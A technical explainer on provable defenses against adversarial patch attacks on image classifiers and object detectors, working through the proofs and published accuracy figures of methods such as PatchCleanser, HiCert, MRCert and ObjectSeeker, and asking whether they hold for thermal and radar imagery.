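# Certified patch defenses for thermal infrared and radar imagery

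## What a certified patch defense promises, and what thermal and radar images are

A certified patch defense protects an image-recognition model against tampering with one part of an image, and comes with a mathematical proof of how far the protection extends. The tampering, called an adversarial patch, is a sticker, painted panel or other local change that an attacker designs to make the model misread the image. *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, a 2023 survey by Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues, describes stickers that make a vehicle's software read a stop sign as a speed limit, and others that hide the sign from an object detector. The first defense with a proof appeared in 2019, and there were 17 by the time of the survey.

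Almost all of this work concerns ordinary photographs. Armed forces also rely on thermal cameras, which record the heat that objects radiate, and on synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds images from microwave echoes. Recognition software now processes both kinds of image, and researchers have published patch attacks on both.

### The threat set

An image classifier receives an array of numbers, x, and returns a label. In a patch attack the attacker picks a bounded region P of that array and may overwrite every pixel inside it with any value at all. Outside P, every pixel keeps its old value. Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, write the altered image as

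x′ = r ⊙ z + (1 − r) ⊙ x

where r is a grid with ones inside P and zeros elsewhere, z is whatever content the attacker likes, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The threat set, A(x), contains every x′ that this formula can produce, over all permitted positions of P and all contents z.

The set is far too large to test member by member. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels fits into a 224 by 224 image at 37,249 positions, and at each position an 8-bit color image allows 256 to the power of 3,072 different contents. There is no limit on how strongly a pixel may change, only on where. (The older type of adversarial example works the other way round: every pixel may change, but only a little.)

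The defense's designer fixes the shape, size and number of patches in advance. The usual choice is one square patch covering about 2% of the image, roughly the 32 by 32 patch just mentioned. Xiang and colleagues count this among the field's main weaknesses, because a real attacker might use several patches, and a patch takes up more of the image as the camera approaches. The proof remains correct but doesn't cover attacks outside the threat set.

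### Surviving attacks, and ruling them out

An empirical defense has survived the attacks tried on it so far. Strack, Waseda and colleagues (2023) tested one for thermal imaging in *Defending Against Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks on Infrared Human Detection*. They pasted random patches into the training images of a person detector and taught it to report patches as well as people. They simulated an attack with warming and cooling pastes worn on the body. Under this attack, average precision, a score of detection quality between 0 and 1, was 0.36 for the ordinary detector and 0.76 for the retrained one. On clean images, the score rose from 0.92 to 0.94.

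Even a test set larger than these 84 images could not show that the defense will stop future attacks, because an attacker who knows how it works may design a patch to get around it. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, which introduced the first defense with a proof, opens with experiments in which simple attacks by someone with full knowledge of the model broke most existing defenses that clean up the input image.

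A certified defense replaces the list of attacks with the words "for every". If F is the defended model and y the correct label of image x, the certificate is a proof that

F(x′) = y for every x′ in A(x).

Such a proof covers patches that nobody has thought of yet and attackers who know the model and the defense in full. Each proof applies to only one image, and for many images the proof fails. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds. *PatchCURE* (2023) gives an example: if certified accuracy is 61.6% against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels, no attacker using a patch of that shape and size can push accuracy on those test images below 61.6%.

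Certified accuracy is easy to over-read because researchers normally compute certificates on clean test images whose labels they know, whereas an operator in the field has an image that may already contain a patch. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that the usual masking-based recovery methods can never certify an image once a patch has changed the undefended model's answer, and it introduces a method that can certify some of these images. In an ImageNet test with patches 16 pixels wide, that method returned the right label with a certificate for 35.1% of the images on which the patch had fooled the undefended model, while PatchCURE did so for none. Certified accuracy is thus mostly a forecast about a population of images, and it is useful only to the extent that the test set resembles what the sensor will deliver. *Position* (2025), a paper on certified robustness in general,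 concludes that the technique is still far from ready for wide deployment as a security measure.

### Recovery and detection

The guarantee above, certified recovery, means that the model returns the right answer despite the patch. Certified detection is a weaker guarantee. The system returns a label and may add a warning, and the proof shows that for every x′ in A(x), either the label is correct or the warning appears. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition for its defense, HiCert. Some other papers require a warning whenever the patch changes the model's original answer, which is equivalent if the original answer was right.

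The weaker promise is easier to meet. The table compares three defenses on ImageNet against a single 32-by-32-pixel patch, using figures from the HiCert and MRCert papers. The agreement rule, the simplest form of certified detection, warns when covering any part of the image changes the label.

| Defense | Guarantee | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Warnings on clean, correctly classified images |
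|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiCert (confidence threshold 0.8) | detection | 82.5% | 82.0% | 48.6% |
| Agreement rule | detection | 82.5% | 69.3% | 16.0% |
| PatchCURE | recovery | 81.4% | 53.4% | none, it always returns a label |

The gap between the detection rows and the recovery row reflects differences in the underlying networks as well as in the guarantee. The last column matters more in practice. HiCert certifies nearly every image that its model classifies correctly, but it also raises a warning on almost half of them when there is no attack.

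Detection can also cope with much larger patches; *PatchCensor* (2021) examines patches of up to a quarter of the image. But someone has to deal with the warnings. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) notes that detection defenses frequently invoke a fallback procedure, and Xiang and colleagues point out that an attacker can deliberately trigger constant warnings so that the system never gives an answer. This may be tolerable at a checkpoint with a guard, but an uncrewed aircraft with a poor data link may have no one to ask, and a vehicle that triggers a warning on every pass gets much of the benefit of camouflage.

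### What a thermal camera measures

All objects emit electromagnetic radiation, and at everyday temperatures this emission is strongest at wavelengths near 10 micrometers, about twenty times the wavelength of visible light. Long-wave thermal cameras record this band. Teledyne FLIR's *Boson Datasheet* (2025), for a widely sold camera module, gives a range of 8 to 14 micrometers. Leaving aside the air in between, the signal from an opaque surface is approximately

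ε · B(T) + (1 − ε) · B(Tₛ)

Here T is the temperature of the surface, and B(T) is the radiation that an ideal emitter at that temperature would emit within the camera's band. The emissivity ε is the fraction of B(T) that the real surface emits. The second term is the radiation that the surface reflects from surroundings at temperature Tₛ. A pixel can therefore turn darker because the surface has cooled, or because its emissivity has dropped while the surroundings are colder than the surface, and the image does not show which happened. *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations* (2023) exploits this with an insulating patch, which appears in the image as an area of nearly uniform gray.

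The resulting image has one brightness channel instead of three color channels, and far less texture than a photograph. Strack and colleagues add that attackers struggle to produce fine patterns or exact pixel values with real materials. The proofs cover attackers with this limitation, because the attacker can write anything into P under the threat set, which is more than physics allows.

Resolution is modest, with the Boson module offering 640 by 512 or 320 by 256 pixels. When Teledyne FLIR (2026) announced a 1280 by 1024 version in June, it still described 640 by 512 as the format of today's high-volume modules. Before the image reaches the recognition model, a step called equalization usually compresses the sensor's 14- or 16-bit values to 8 bits.

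### What synthetic aperture radar measures

A thermal camera only receives radiation, while SAR transmits microwave pulses and records their echoes. The delay of an echo gives the range, or distance, to whatever reflected it. Separating objects in azimuth, the direction of flight, is harder because a radar's resolution in that direction depends on the length of its antenna. According to NASA's *What is Synthetic Aperture Radar?*, achieving a resolution of 10 meters from orbit at a wavelength of 5 centimeters would require an antenna about 4,250 meters long.

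SAR gets around this by sending pulses from a short antenna at many points along its path. A computer then combines the echoes as though one very long antenna had received them. IEEE's *Spaceborne radar* describes hundreds or thousands of pulse positions. The combination is coherent, meaning it uses the phase of each echo (where the wave is in its cycle) as well as its strength. Each SAR pixel is therefore calculated from many echoes, and each echo contributes to many pixels.

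In SAR images, corners between a wall and the ground, or between the plates of a vehicle, appear very bright because they reflect the pulse straight back to the sensor. Smooth tarmac appears dark because it reflects the pulse away. Tall objects cast radar shadows and seem to lean toward the sensor. A grainy pattern called speckle covers the whole image because each pixel sums the echoes of many small reflectors that the radar cannot separate.

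Military users want both sensors because each makes up for the other's weaknesses. A thermal camera works in the dark and transmits nothing that could give it away, and a running engine or a person stands out against cooler ground. The camera is also small, and Teledyne FLIR's *Boson* page lists uncrewed aircraft among the uses of a module that draws as little as 600 milliwatts. But it can't see through thick cloud. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research center, says SAR works through thick clouds, heavy rain and complete darkness. Its *Synthetic Aperture Radar* fact sheet gives a resolution of 4 inches and lists reconnaissance, precision guidance and targeting as fields of work. Sandia also couples its radars to automatic target recognition, software that identifies objects without a human analyst and that a patch attack would try to fool.

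### Where researchers have scored patch certificates

The published certificates cover only a few test sets. Most classification results come from ImageNet, which contains web photographs in 1,000 categories, its ten-category subset ImageNette, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain very small photographs. HiCert and PatchCensor add GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, and PatchCensor also uses Food-101. Early work included MNIST, a set of single-channel images of handwritten digits, so the lack of color in thermal and radar images is not an obstacle in itself.

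For scenes with several objects, *PatchDEMUX* (2025) certifies lists of labels on MS-COCO 2014 and PASCAL VOC 2007, two collections of everyday scenes. On MS-COCO it reaches 56% certified precision at 50% certified recall, which means half of the correct labels are guaranteed to appear in the output and at least 56% of the labels in the output are guaranteed to be correct. It lists as a limitation that many objects in MS-COCO are small relative to the image, as vehicles in surveillance frames usually are. *ObjectSeeker* (2022) certifies object detectors, one object at a time, against patches that would hide the object. Work on detectors has also used KITTI, a dataset of street scenes filmed from a car. Military subjects appear incidentally, as in the ImageNet photograph of a military aircraft that Zhou and colleagues use to illustrate HiCert.

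Searches on 6 December 2026 found no published patch certificate computed on thermal or SAR images, though defense laboratories may hold unpublished results. Attacks on both kinds of image have been published. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) lists five physical attacks on infrared person detection. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026) describes a patch that makes a radar detector miss objects or report false ones, but physically building the patch remains future work.

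The existing defenses for these sensors are empirical. For thermal images, there is the random-patch training of Strack and colleagues, and more recently *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling* (2026), which trains detectors on attacked images and notes that earlier work of this type concentrated on color images. For radar, the closest work is *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026), which generates views of a target from other radar angles and classifies those. Under an attack that adds three artificial reflectors to the target, the undefended classifier was right 30.5% of the time and the best version of the defense 85.6%. The paper compares its defense with randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the image and can certify against small changes spread over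 all pixels. However, the paper's results are accuracies under particular attacks, and it offers no guarantee against a patch.

Software for an existing certificate would accept thermal or radar images, because the threat set A(x) is defined on an array of numbers, regardless of the sensor. Applying the certificate to a physical attack requires a further assumption, which Xiang and colleagues state only briefly, that when an attacker attaches a printed patch to a scene, the images captured from that scene belong to A(x). This is a fair approximation for a sticker photographed in daylight. It needs to be checked for thermal and radar sensors, because a thermal camera's equalization step uses statistics of the whole frame and a radar spreads each echo over many pixels, so a patch could change pixels outside the area it covers. Certified accuracy also depends on whether the model can still recognize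 an object when much of the image is missing, which may differ between photographs, thermal images and radar images of the same object. *AdvDyn* (2026), which studies thermal patch attacks, finds that the physics of imaging limits any direct transfer of methods from visible light. For defenses, it is still an open question which parts of the proofs depend on the sensor and whether those parts hold for thermal and radar images.

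## Masking certificates for classifiers and detectors

Hiding the tampered part of an image removes the attacker's influence, but the defender doesn't know which part that is. Masking certificates therefore rely on covering the image in many places, one at a time, so that at least one mask must hide the whole patch. It is hard to tell which of the resulting predictions to trust. Minority Reports, an early masking defense, raised an alarm when the predictions disagreed but did not recover the correct label. In *PatchCleanser*, Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) showed how to recover it, and most later masking defenses build on their procedure.

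PatchCleanser also works with any image classifier. Most earlier certified classifiers needed networks in which each internal feature depends on a small part of the image. The best of them classified only about 55% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly, while undefended networks of the time reached 80 to 90%.

### Two rounds of masks

The defender first fixes a set of masks, M. A mask m is a grid with zeros on the pixels it hides and ones everywhere else, so x ⊙ m is the image x with one rectangle blanked out. M must be covering, meaning that for every patch position in the threat set, at least one mask in M hides the entire patch.

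In the first round, an ordinary classifier f labels the image once under each mask. If all the labels agree, as they usually do on a clean image, PatchCleanser returns that label. Disagreement suggests a patch, because a mask that hides the patch tends to bring back the true label, while the attacker may control the label under all the other masks. A majority vote would not help, because with 36 masks the attacker might still control the label under 35 of them.

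If the first-round labels disagree, PatchCleanser runs a second round. It goes through the masks whose labels differed from the majority one at a time, keeping each in place while adding every mask in M in turn as a second mask. If all of these two-mask images get the same label, PatchCleanser returns that label. Otherwise, it tries the next mask whose label differed from the majority. If none of these masks leads to a unanimous label, PatchCleanser returns the majority label from the first round.

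If the first mask hides the patch, any second mask covers only clean pixels, so the label should not change. If the first mask misses the patch, one of the second masks will hide it, and the true label will appear among the false ones.

### Why the right label comes out

The certificate for a clean image x with true label y rests on one condition, which Xiang and colleagues call two-mask correctness:

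f(x ⊙ m₀ ⊙ m₁) = y for all m₀ and m₁ in M.

The two masks may be the same, so the condition includes every image with a single mask. The link to attacked images is a simple equality. If x′ is a patched version of x, and m hides the whole patch, then

x′ ⊙ m = x ⊙ m

because the two images differed only under the mask. PatchCleanser can return a label at three points, and the label is y at each of them.

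If the first round was unanimous, the shared label must be y. At least one mask hid the patch, which made the input identical to the clean image with the same mask, so the classifier labeled it y.

Suppose instead that a dissenting mask passed the second round, which means all its two-mask labels agreed. One of the second masks hid the patch, whether or not the first mask did, and that two-mask image received the label y. All the two-mask labels were therefore y.

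In the remaining case, no dissenter passed and PatchCleanser returned the majority label. If that label were wrong, the mask that hid the patch would have been a dissenter, because it gave y. It would also have passed, because adding any second mask would have produced a clean two-mask image with the label y. Since no dissenter passed, the majority label must be y.

To certify a test image, the defender runs the classifier on the image under every pair of masks and checks that all the predicted labels are correct. No simulated attack is needed. An image that fails this check may still be safe, because two-mask correctness is sufficient for the guarantee but not necessary. The proof depends on the sensor mainly through the equality x′ ⊙ m = x ⊙ m. If an attack also changes pixels that the mask leaves visible, the equality fails and the proof no longer applies.

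### How large the masks must be

The masks could have the same size as the patch and sit at every possible position. For a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image, this would take 37,249 masks and almost 700 million pairs. PatchCleanser uses fewer and larger masks. If neighboring masks start s pixels apart (the stride) and the patch is p pixels wide, the mask width m must be at least

m = p + s − 1.

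A mask at the left edge covers pixels 0 to m − 1. A patch that extends past its right side must start at pixel m − p + 1 or later. The next mask starts at pixel s, so it covers the leftmost such patch if s is at most m − p + 1.

The stride depends on how many masks the defender has the compute to evaluate. For an image n pixels wide and k masks per axis, the stride is (n − p + 1)/k, rounded up. With n = 224, p = 32 and k = 6, 193/6 ≈ 32.2, so the stride is 33 and the mask width is 32 + 33 − 1 = 64. The masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160, where the last is shifted to end at the edge of the image. Six positions on each axis make 36 masks, or 666 different pairs if a mask may be paired with itself.

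Each of these masks hides about 8% of the image, four times the area of the patch, and two masks side by side hide about 16%. The classifier must recognize the object under every such pair.

The masks can fail to cover a patch that is even one pixel wider than estimated. A patch 33 pixels wide that starts at pixel 32 extends one pixel past the right edge of the first mask and one pixel past the left edge of the second, so none of the six mask positions covers it. Overestimating the patch size does much less harm. When Xiang and colleagues assumed a patch with four times the real area, clean accuracy barely changed. Certified accuracy fell gradually but stayed above that of every earlier defense.

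### What PatchCleanser certifies

With 36 masks and a vision transformer as the classifier, PatchCleanser labeled 83.9% of clean ImageNet images correctly, against 84.8% for the same network without a defense. Certified accuracy was 62.1% for a square patch covering 2% of the image, compared with 26.0% for the best earlier defense. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy fell to 46.1% for a patch of 64 by 64 pixels and 20.5% for one of 112 by 112, which covers a quarter of the image.

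Certified accuracy depends at least as much on how hard the classes are to tell apart as on the patch. On ImageNette, which has only ten well-separated categories, certified accuracy against the 2% patch was 96.4%. Certified accuracy on one dataset is therefore a poor predictor of certified accuracy on another.

The drawback is computing time, since the 36-mask version needed about 0.67 seconds per image. A version tuned for speed needed 0.08 seconds, but its larger masks lowered certified accuracy to 44.3%.

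The proof also works for other patch shapes and for multiple patches, provided that the mask set covers whatever the attacker may use. Xiang and colleagues showed that six mask shapes are enough to hide any rectangle covering up to 1% of the pixels, from long thin strips to squares. On 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy against all these rectangles was 49.8%, compared with 68.2% against a 1% square alone.

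Certifying against several patches is harder than certifying against one. For two patches, each mask becomes a combination of two masks, and the certificate must hold for every combination of four. Certified accuracy on the same sample was 45.8% against two 1% squares and 63.2% against one 2% square. The attacker changes the same number of pixels in both cases, but with two patches the classifier has much less of the image to work with. *PatchDEMUX* extends double masking to classifiers that return several labels per image.

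### Attempts to make masking cheaper

*PatchCURE* applies the two rounds of masks to an intermediate feature map, the grid of values that the network's early layers compute from the image, so those layers run once per image instead of once per mask. A mask on the feature map can remove all of the patch's influence only if each early feature depends on just a small part of the image. The method is therefore faster than PatchCleanser but brings back some of the restriction on network design that PatchCleanser had removed.

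CertMask, from November 2025, drops PatchCleanser's second round of masking. Lyu and colleagues arrange the masks so that every possible patch lies under at least k of them, with k = 6 in their main tests. If the predicted labels for all the masked images agree, CertMask returns that label. If they disagree, it returns the label that appears exactly k times, or the majority label if there is none. Lyu and colleagues report 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet against a 2% patch, 13.4 percentage points above PatchCleanser.

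That figure needs caution because the theorems in *CertMask* show only how many masks it takes to hide every possible patch k times. They don't show that the counting rule then returns the right label. The following counterargument is derived from the rule and is not a published result. Suppose that exactly six masks hide the patch and all give the true label. A seventh mask that hides all but a sliver of the patch may well give the true label too. The true label then appears seven times and fails the "exactly six" test. If the attacker's label dominates the remaining masks, CertMask returns that label as the majority.

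PatchCleanser uses a second round to rule out this kind of failure. The 75.5% is also close to the 74.3% that Xiang and colleagues measured for Minority Reports, which checks single masks and guarantees only an alarm. Unless someone proves the counting rule, PatchCleanser's 62.1% is the safer figure for guaranteed recovery at this patch size.

The saving in computation is doubtful as well. For a 32-pixel patch, 48-pixel masks and sixfold coverage (three masks deep on one axis and two on the other), CertMask's formula gives

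⌈3 · 224 / (48 − 32)⌉ × ⌈2 · 224 / (48 − 32)⌉ = 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks.

PatchCleanser starts with 36 masked images and needs at most 666 pairs. CertMask's running time grows more slowly as the number of masks rises, but in this configuration CertMask starts with many more masks.

### Detecting a patch when the classifier is unsteady

A defender who needs only an alarm can apply one mask at a time. The agreement rule, the simplest form of certified detection, raises an alarm whenever some mask changes the label. It certifies a clean image if the classifier gives the true label under every mask. If a patch then causes a wrong label, the mask that covers the patch restores the true one, and this change raises the alarm.

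An image loses this certificate if the classifier mislabels even one masked version of it. Zhou and colleagues show a German 50 km/h sign that the classifier labels correctly without a mask but labels as a 100 km/h sign under some masks. They call such images inconsistent and designed HiCert (December 2025) to certify many of them. HiCert certifies a clean image if the classifier's confidence, a score between 0 and 1, is below a threshold τ for every mislabeled masked version. In operation, it warns if any mask changes the label or if the confidence for any masked version is below τ.

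The proof again uses the mask that hides the patch. Under this mask, the patched and clean images are identical, so they get the same label. If that label is correct, it differs from the wrong label predicted for the unmasked patched image, and HiCert warns. If it is wrong, the certificate guarantees that its confidence is below τ, which also triggers a warning.

How useful this is depends on the threshold τ. On ImageNet with a 32-pixel patch, raising τ from 0.5 to 0.9 increases certified accuracy from 77.9% to 82.4%, but it also increases the share of correctly classified clean images that trigger a warning from 25.6% to 83.4%. At τ = 1, HiCert would certify every image but also warn about every one. The low end of the range seems to offer the better trade-off, since τ = 0.5 raises certified accuracy by 8.6 points over the agreement rule and false alarms by 9.6 points.

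HiCert can also certify images that the classifier gets wrong without any patch. For these images, the certificate guarantees a warning on the original and on every patched version that the classifier still mislabels. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tests, only one of 8,751 misclassified ImageNet images met the agreement rule's condition, while HiCert with τ = 0.8 certified about two thirds of them. This matters for sensors on which classifiers make more mistakes, although it will also produce more warnings.

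### Images that may already carry a patch

Researchers compute certificates like these before deployment, on clean images whose labels they know. Xiang and colleagues state that they do not aim to guarantee the answer for an individual image encountered in deployment.

A system can run the two-mask check in the field by using the classifier's prediction in place of the true label. It issues a certificate if every two-mask version of an incoming image gets the same label as the image itself. The impossibility result from *MRCert*, mentioned above, applies to this check. Zhou and colleagues show that after a successful attack on an image that was certifiable when clean, hiding the patch restores the original label, which differs from the label on the patched image, so the check fails. The system issues no false certificate in this case, but the operator has no certified label to rely on during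 a successful attack, which is the situation the defense is meant for.

MRCert does better by using up to four masks at once. If the incoming image differs from a clean image only in one patched region, then changing that region again can restore the clean image. A proof that the output stays the same under every one-patch change to the incoming image therefore also covers the clean original. If the incoming image already has a patch, the proof must allow for two patches, the real one and a hypothetical second one.

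MRCert handles this in steps:

- It first checks whether the image's label survives every pair of masks. If so, it returns that label, and it adds a certificate if the label also survives every set of three.
- If the label doesn't survive, MRCert looks for a first mask under which the label stays the same when any two more masks are added. It returns the label found there. It adds a certificate if there is a first mask under which the label survives any three more.
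- If this fails too, MRCert makes a best effort on the assumption that there are two patches, but issues no certificate.

If the input contains at most one patch, no larger than the size limit, the certificate guarantees that the returned label is the one MRCert would have given for the clean image. That label can still be wrong if the classifier would have misclassified the clean image.

Zhou and colleagues estimate in advance how often this will work by computing a round-trip certified accuracy on clean test images. An image counts if its label is correct and stays the same under every combination of four masks. All patched versions of that image then receive the right label and a certificate. The table gives their ImageNet results.

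| Certified accuracy on ImageNet | 16-pixel patch | 32-pixel patch |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCURE, certificate for the clean image | 63.5% | 53.4% |
| MRCert, certificate for the clean image | 57.8% | 39.5% |
| MRCert, round trip | 38.7% | 15.6% |

The steep drop in the last row is expected with four masks, since four of the 64-pixel masks calculated earlier can hide almost a third of the image.

The adversarial certified accuracy of 35.1% reported earlier for 16-pixel patches was measured by attacking 500 ImageNet images and scoring only those where the patch fooled the undefended classifier. With 32-pixel patches it was 24.8%. Both figures were measured against one attack, and another attack might lower them. The round-trip figures are lower bounds that hold against every attack in the threat set, but they cover all test images, including those where the attack failed, so 35.1% can be lower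 than the round-trip figure of 38.7% without contradiction.

### Certifying object detectors

A surveillance frame may contain several vehicles or none, so an object detector returns a list of labeled boxes. The two main certificates for detectors address hiding attacks, in which a patch makes the detector miss an object. Researchers certify each object separately and report certified recall, the share of all objects in the test set that no patch in the threat set can hide.

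*DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) presented the first such defense. It runs an ordinary detector, the base detector, alongside a more robust network that only estimates where objects are present. Each feature of the robust network depends on an area of 33 by 33 pixels, so a small patch can corrupt only some of the features. The network classifies overlapping windows of the feature grid, adds up their scores and converts the sums into a yes-or-no objectness map.

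DetectorGuard then compares this map with the boxes from the base detector. If a box overlaps a positive area, it accounts for the objectness inside it. If the map is empty where a box lies, DetectorGuard still accepts the box, since the robust network misses many objects. If a large cluster of positive cells has no box, DetectorGuard raises an alarm and withholds its output.

The certification procedure checks each patch position in turn. The robust network clips negative evidence to zero, so an attacker trying to hide an object can reduce a corrupted feature's evidence for it to zero but no lower. The procedure sets this evidence to zero for every feature the patch could touch and recomputes the map. If a large enough cluster remains inside the object's box for every patch position, either the base detector reports a box there or the alarm goes off. Certified recall counts either outcome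 as a success, even if the reported box covers only part of the object or has the wrong label.

DetectorGuard raised false alarms on 0.9% to 4.0% of clean images, depending on the dataset and the base detector. Its certified recall was low, even though Xiang and Mittal used a 32-pixel patch that covered only 0.6% of each 416-by-416-pixel image. On PASCAL VOC, with YOLOv4 as the base detector, they certified 24.6% of the objects against patches far from the object and 7.5% against patches on top of it. On the street scenes of KITTI, the figures were 30.6% and 2.1%. They attributed the low recall partly to object size, since more than 44% of the objects in MS-COCO are smaller than the patch.

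*ObjectSeeker* (2022) returns bounding boxes without raising alarms, and the defender doesn't need to know the patch's size or shape to run it. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines, evenly spaced, across the image. For each line, it blanks out one side and runs an ordinary detector on the other, then swaps the sides, for a total of 120 masked images. If a line doesn't cut through the patch, one of its two masked images hides the patch completely. The detector can still find the object in that image if enough of it is visible.

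The detector often finds the same object in many masked images, so ObjectSeeker prunes the boxes. It also runs the detector on the unmasked image and discards a box from a masked image if more than 60% of the box's area lies inside a box of the same class from the unmasked image. It then groups the remaining boxes and merges each group into one box.

An attacker might try to exploit the pruning by planting a false box that absorbs the good one. The certificate rules this out with a condition on areas. For every patch position, there must be a masked image without the patch in which the detector finds a box b of the right class such that

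(0.6 · |b| − |b outside the object|) / |object| > T,

where |·| stands for area and T sets how much of the object the final box must cover. If no other box absorbs b, then b itself covers enough of the object. If another box does absorb it, that box contains more than 60% of b, and even after subtracting everything in b that lies outside the object, enough of the object remains covered. Merging boxes can only enlarge them.

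The main experiments use T = 0, so an object counts as detected if any box with the right label overlaps it at all. This is much weaker than the usual standard in object detection, where the overlap of the two boxes must be at least half of their combined area. Such a detection may be enough to alert an operator, but not to aim at or measure a vehicle.

The table compares the two defenses with YOLOR as the base detector and a square patch covering 1% of the image. The figures come from *ObjectSeeker*. A patch is "far" if more than 10% of the image's height and width separates it from the object, "over" if any of its pixels fall inside the object's box, and "near" otherwise. The detector was set to find 80% of the objects in clean VOC images and 60% in clean COCO images.

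| Certified recall | Patch far | Patch near | Patch over |
|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectSeeker, PASCAL VOC | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| DetectorGuard, PASCAL VOC | 32.7% | 25.1% | 12.0% |
| ObjectSeeker, MS-COCO | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |
| DetectorGuard, MS-COCO | 13.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |

ObjectSeeker certifies more objects than DetectorGuard in every column, even though it also guarantees the label, which DetectorGuard does not. Neither certificate limits how many false boxes an attacker can add, so a defended detector could still report vehicles that aren't there.

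Material attached to a vehicle to hide it is an "over" patch. The guarantees are weakest for these patches and also decline fastest. When the patch grows from 1% to 10% of the image, ObjectSeeker's certified recall hardly changes for far and near patches but drops for patches over the object. Raising T has a similar effect, because the worst position for a patch is often the middle of the object, where each line that avoids the patch leaves only part of the object visible. Splitting the patch in two lowers certified recall further. On 200 VOC images with two patches of 0.5% each, ObjectSeeker certified 51.7% of the objects when the patches were far away and 5.1% when they were over the object.

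## Ablation certificates, and four conditions behind both kinds

PatchCleanser hides at most about a sixth of the image at a time. Defenses with ablation certificates instead hide all but one small piece at a time and count how often the classifier outputs each label. A patch can corrupt only the pieces it touches. If one label leads by enough votes, corrupting all of those pieces can't change the winner.

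Earlier defenses of this type kept pixels chosen at random, which works poorly against a patch. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, give the example of a 3-by-3 patch in an 8-by-8 image. Four random pixels include part of the patch 46% of the time, while a 2-by-2 block overlaps it in only 25% of positions. Connected pieces are also easier to recognize, and there are few enough to classify every one. Levine and Feizi call their method derandomized smoothing because it counts the votes exactly, whereas smoothing with random noise estimates the count from samples. On CIFAR-10, exact counting alone raised certified accuracy from 50.4% to 57.4% for 5-by-5 patches.

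### How many votes a patch can change

The standard version uses vertical bands. In an image w pixels wide, a band of width b can start at any column, and a band that runs off the right edge continues at the left. This gives w bands. The classifier labels each band separately, and n_c(x) is the number of bands with label c. The defended model returns the label with the highest count.

Suppose a patch m pixels wide begins at column i. A band overlaps it only if the band starts somewhere from column i − b + 1 to column i + m − 1. The number of bands the patch can touch is therefore

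Δ = m + b − 1.

All other bands are identical in the clean and the patched image, so they get the same labels. The masking proof relies on the same kind of equality.

In the worst case, every touched band switches from the leading label c to the same rival label c′. The leader loses Δ votes and the rival gains Δ, so the lead shrinks by 2Δ. The answer is safe if

n_c(x) > n_c′(x) + 2Δ for every other label c′.

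In a 224-pixel image with 19-pixel bands, a 32-pixel patch touches 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 bands, so the lead must exceed 100 votes. If the count is 160 to 55, the worst attack leaves 110 to 105 and the certificate holds. If the count is 160 to 62, an attack could produce 110 to 112, so the certificate does not hold.

A lead of exactly 100 could end in a tie. Levine and Feizi break ties in favor of the lower-numbered label, so a lead of 100 is enough if the leading label has a lower number than its rival. Otherwise, the lead must be at least 101.

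The defender uses the patch size only when checking the lead, so one vote count is enough to check any patch size. The lead of 105 in the example covers patches up to 34 pixels wide, and a unanimous vote would cover patches up to 93 pixels wide. With PatchCleanser, in contrast, the defender has to choose a patch size in advance and make the masks suit it.

The proof doesn't depend on the patch's height either. Although Levine and Feizi state their theorem for square patches, the proof also covers an attack that fills 32 neighboring columns from top to bottom. But a horizontal line one pixel high across the whole image touches all 224 bands, so there is no guarantee against it.

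Levine and Feizi also let the classifier abstain on a band or vote for several labels at once. The bound still holds because each band changes a label's count by at most one. On MNIST, where many bands are completely black, this change raised the best certified accuracy from 22.2% to 53.2%. It made almost no difference on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have some content in nearly every band.

### Square blocks instead of bands

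Block ablation keeps one b by b block of pixels. The block can start at any pixel, so a 224 by 224 image gives 50,176 votes, and an m by m patch can affect up to (m + b − 1)² of them. The rule for the lead is the same.

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, found that certified accuracy on ImageNet was up to 5 points lower with blocks than with bands, even after a search over block sizes. Levine and Feizi had also found bands better on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Bands did better even though blocks show the classifier more of the image at a similar threshold. Against a 32-pixel patch, the leading class needs a margin of about 45% of all votes with either a 75-pixel block or a 19-pixel band, but the block contains 5,625 pixels, about a third more than the band. Bands probably do better because each one crosses an object from top to bottom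 and so catches several of its parts, while many blocks land on plain background.

### Painted masks and dropped tokens

The defense's accuracy depends on how well the classifier recognizes an object from a narrow strip. Levine and Feizi used convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a complete grid of pixels. On ImageNet, their defense classified 44.6% of clean images correctly and certified 13.9% against patches of 42 by 42 pixels.

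Salman and colleagues used vision transformers instead. A vision transformer cuts a 224-pixel image into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each square into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the square's position. It can process any number of tokens, so the defense drops the tokens for completely hidden squares. When the visible band is 19 pixels wide, 28 or 42 of the 196 tokens remain. Partly visible squares are kept, with their hidden pixels set to zero.

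A convolutional network can't skip part of the grid, so the defender has to fill the hidden area, usually with black, and the fill can mislead the network. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) tested a standard convolutional network, ResNet-50, on ImageNet photographs with random squares blacked out. When half the image was black, its predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". A vision transformer with the same squares left out of its input usually kept its original prediction or chose a related class. Retraining the convolutional network on partly blacked-out images removed much of the problem.

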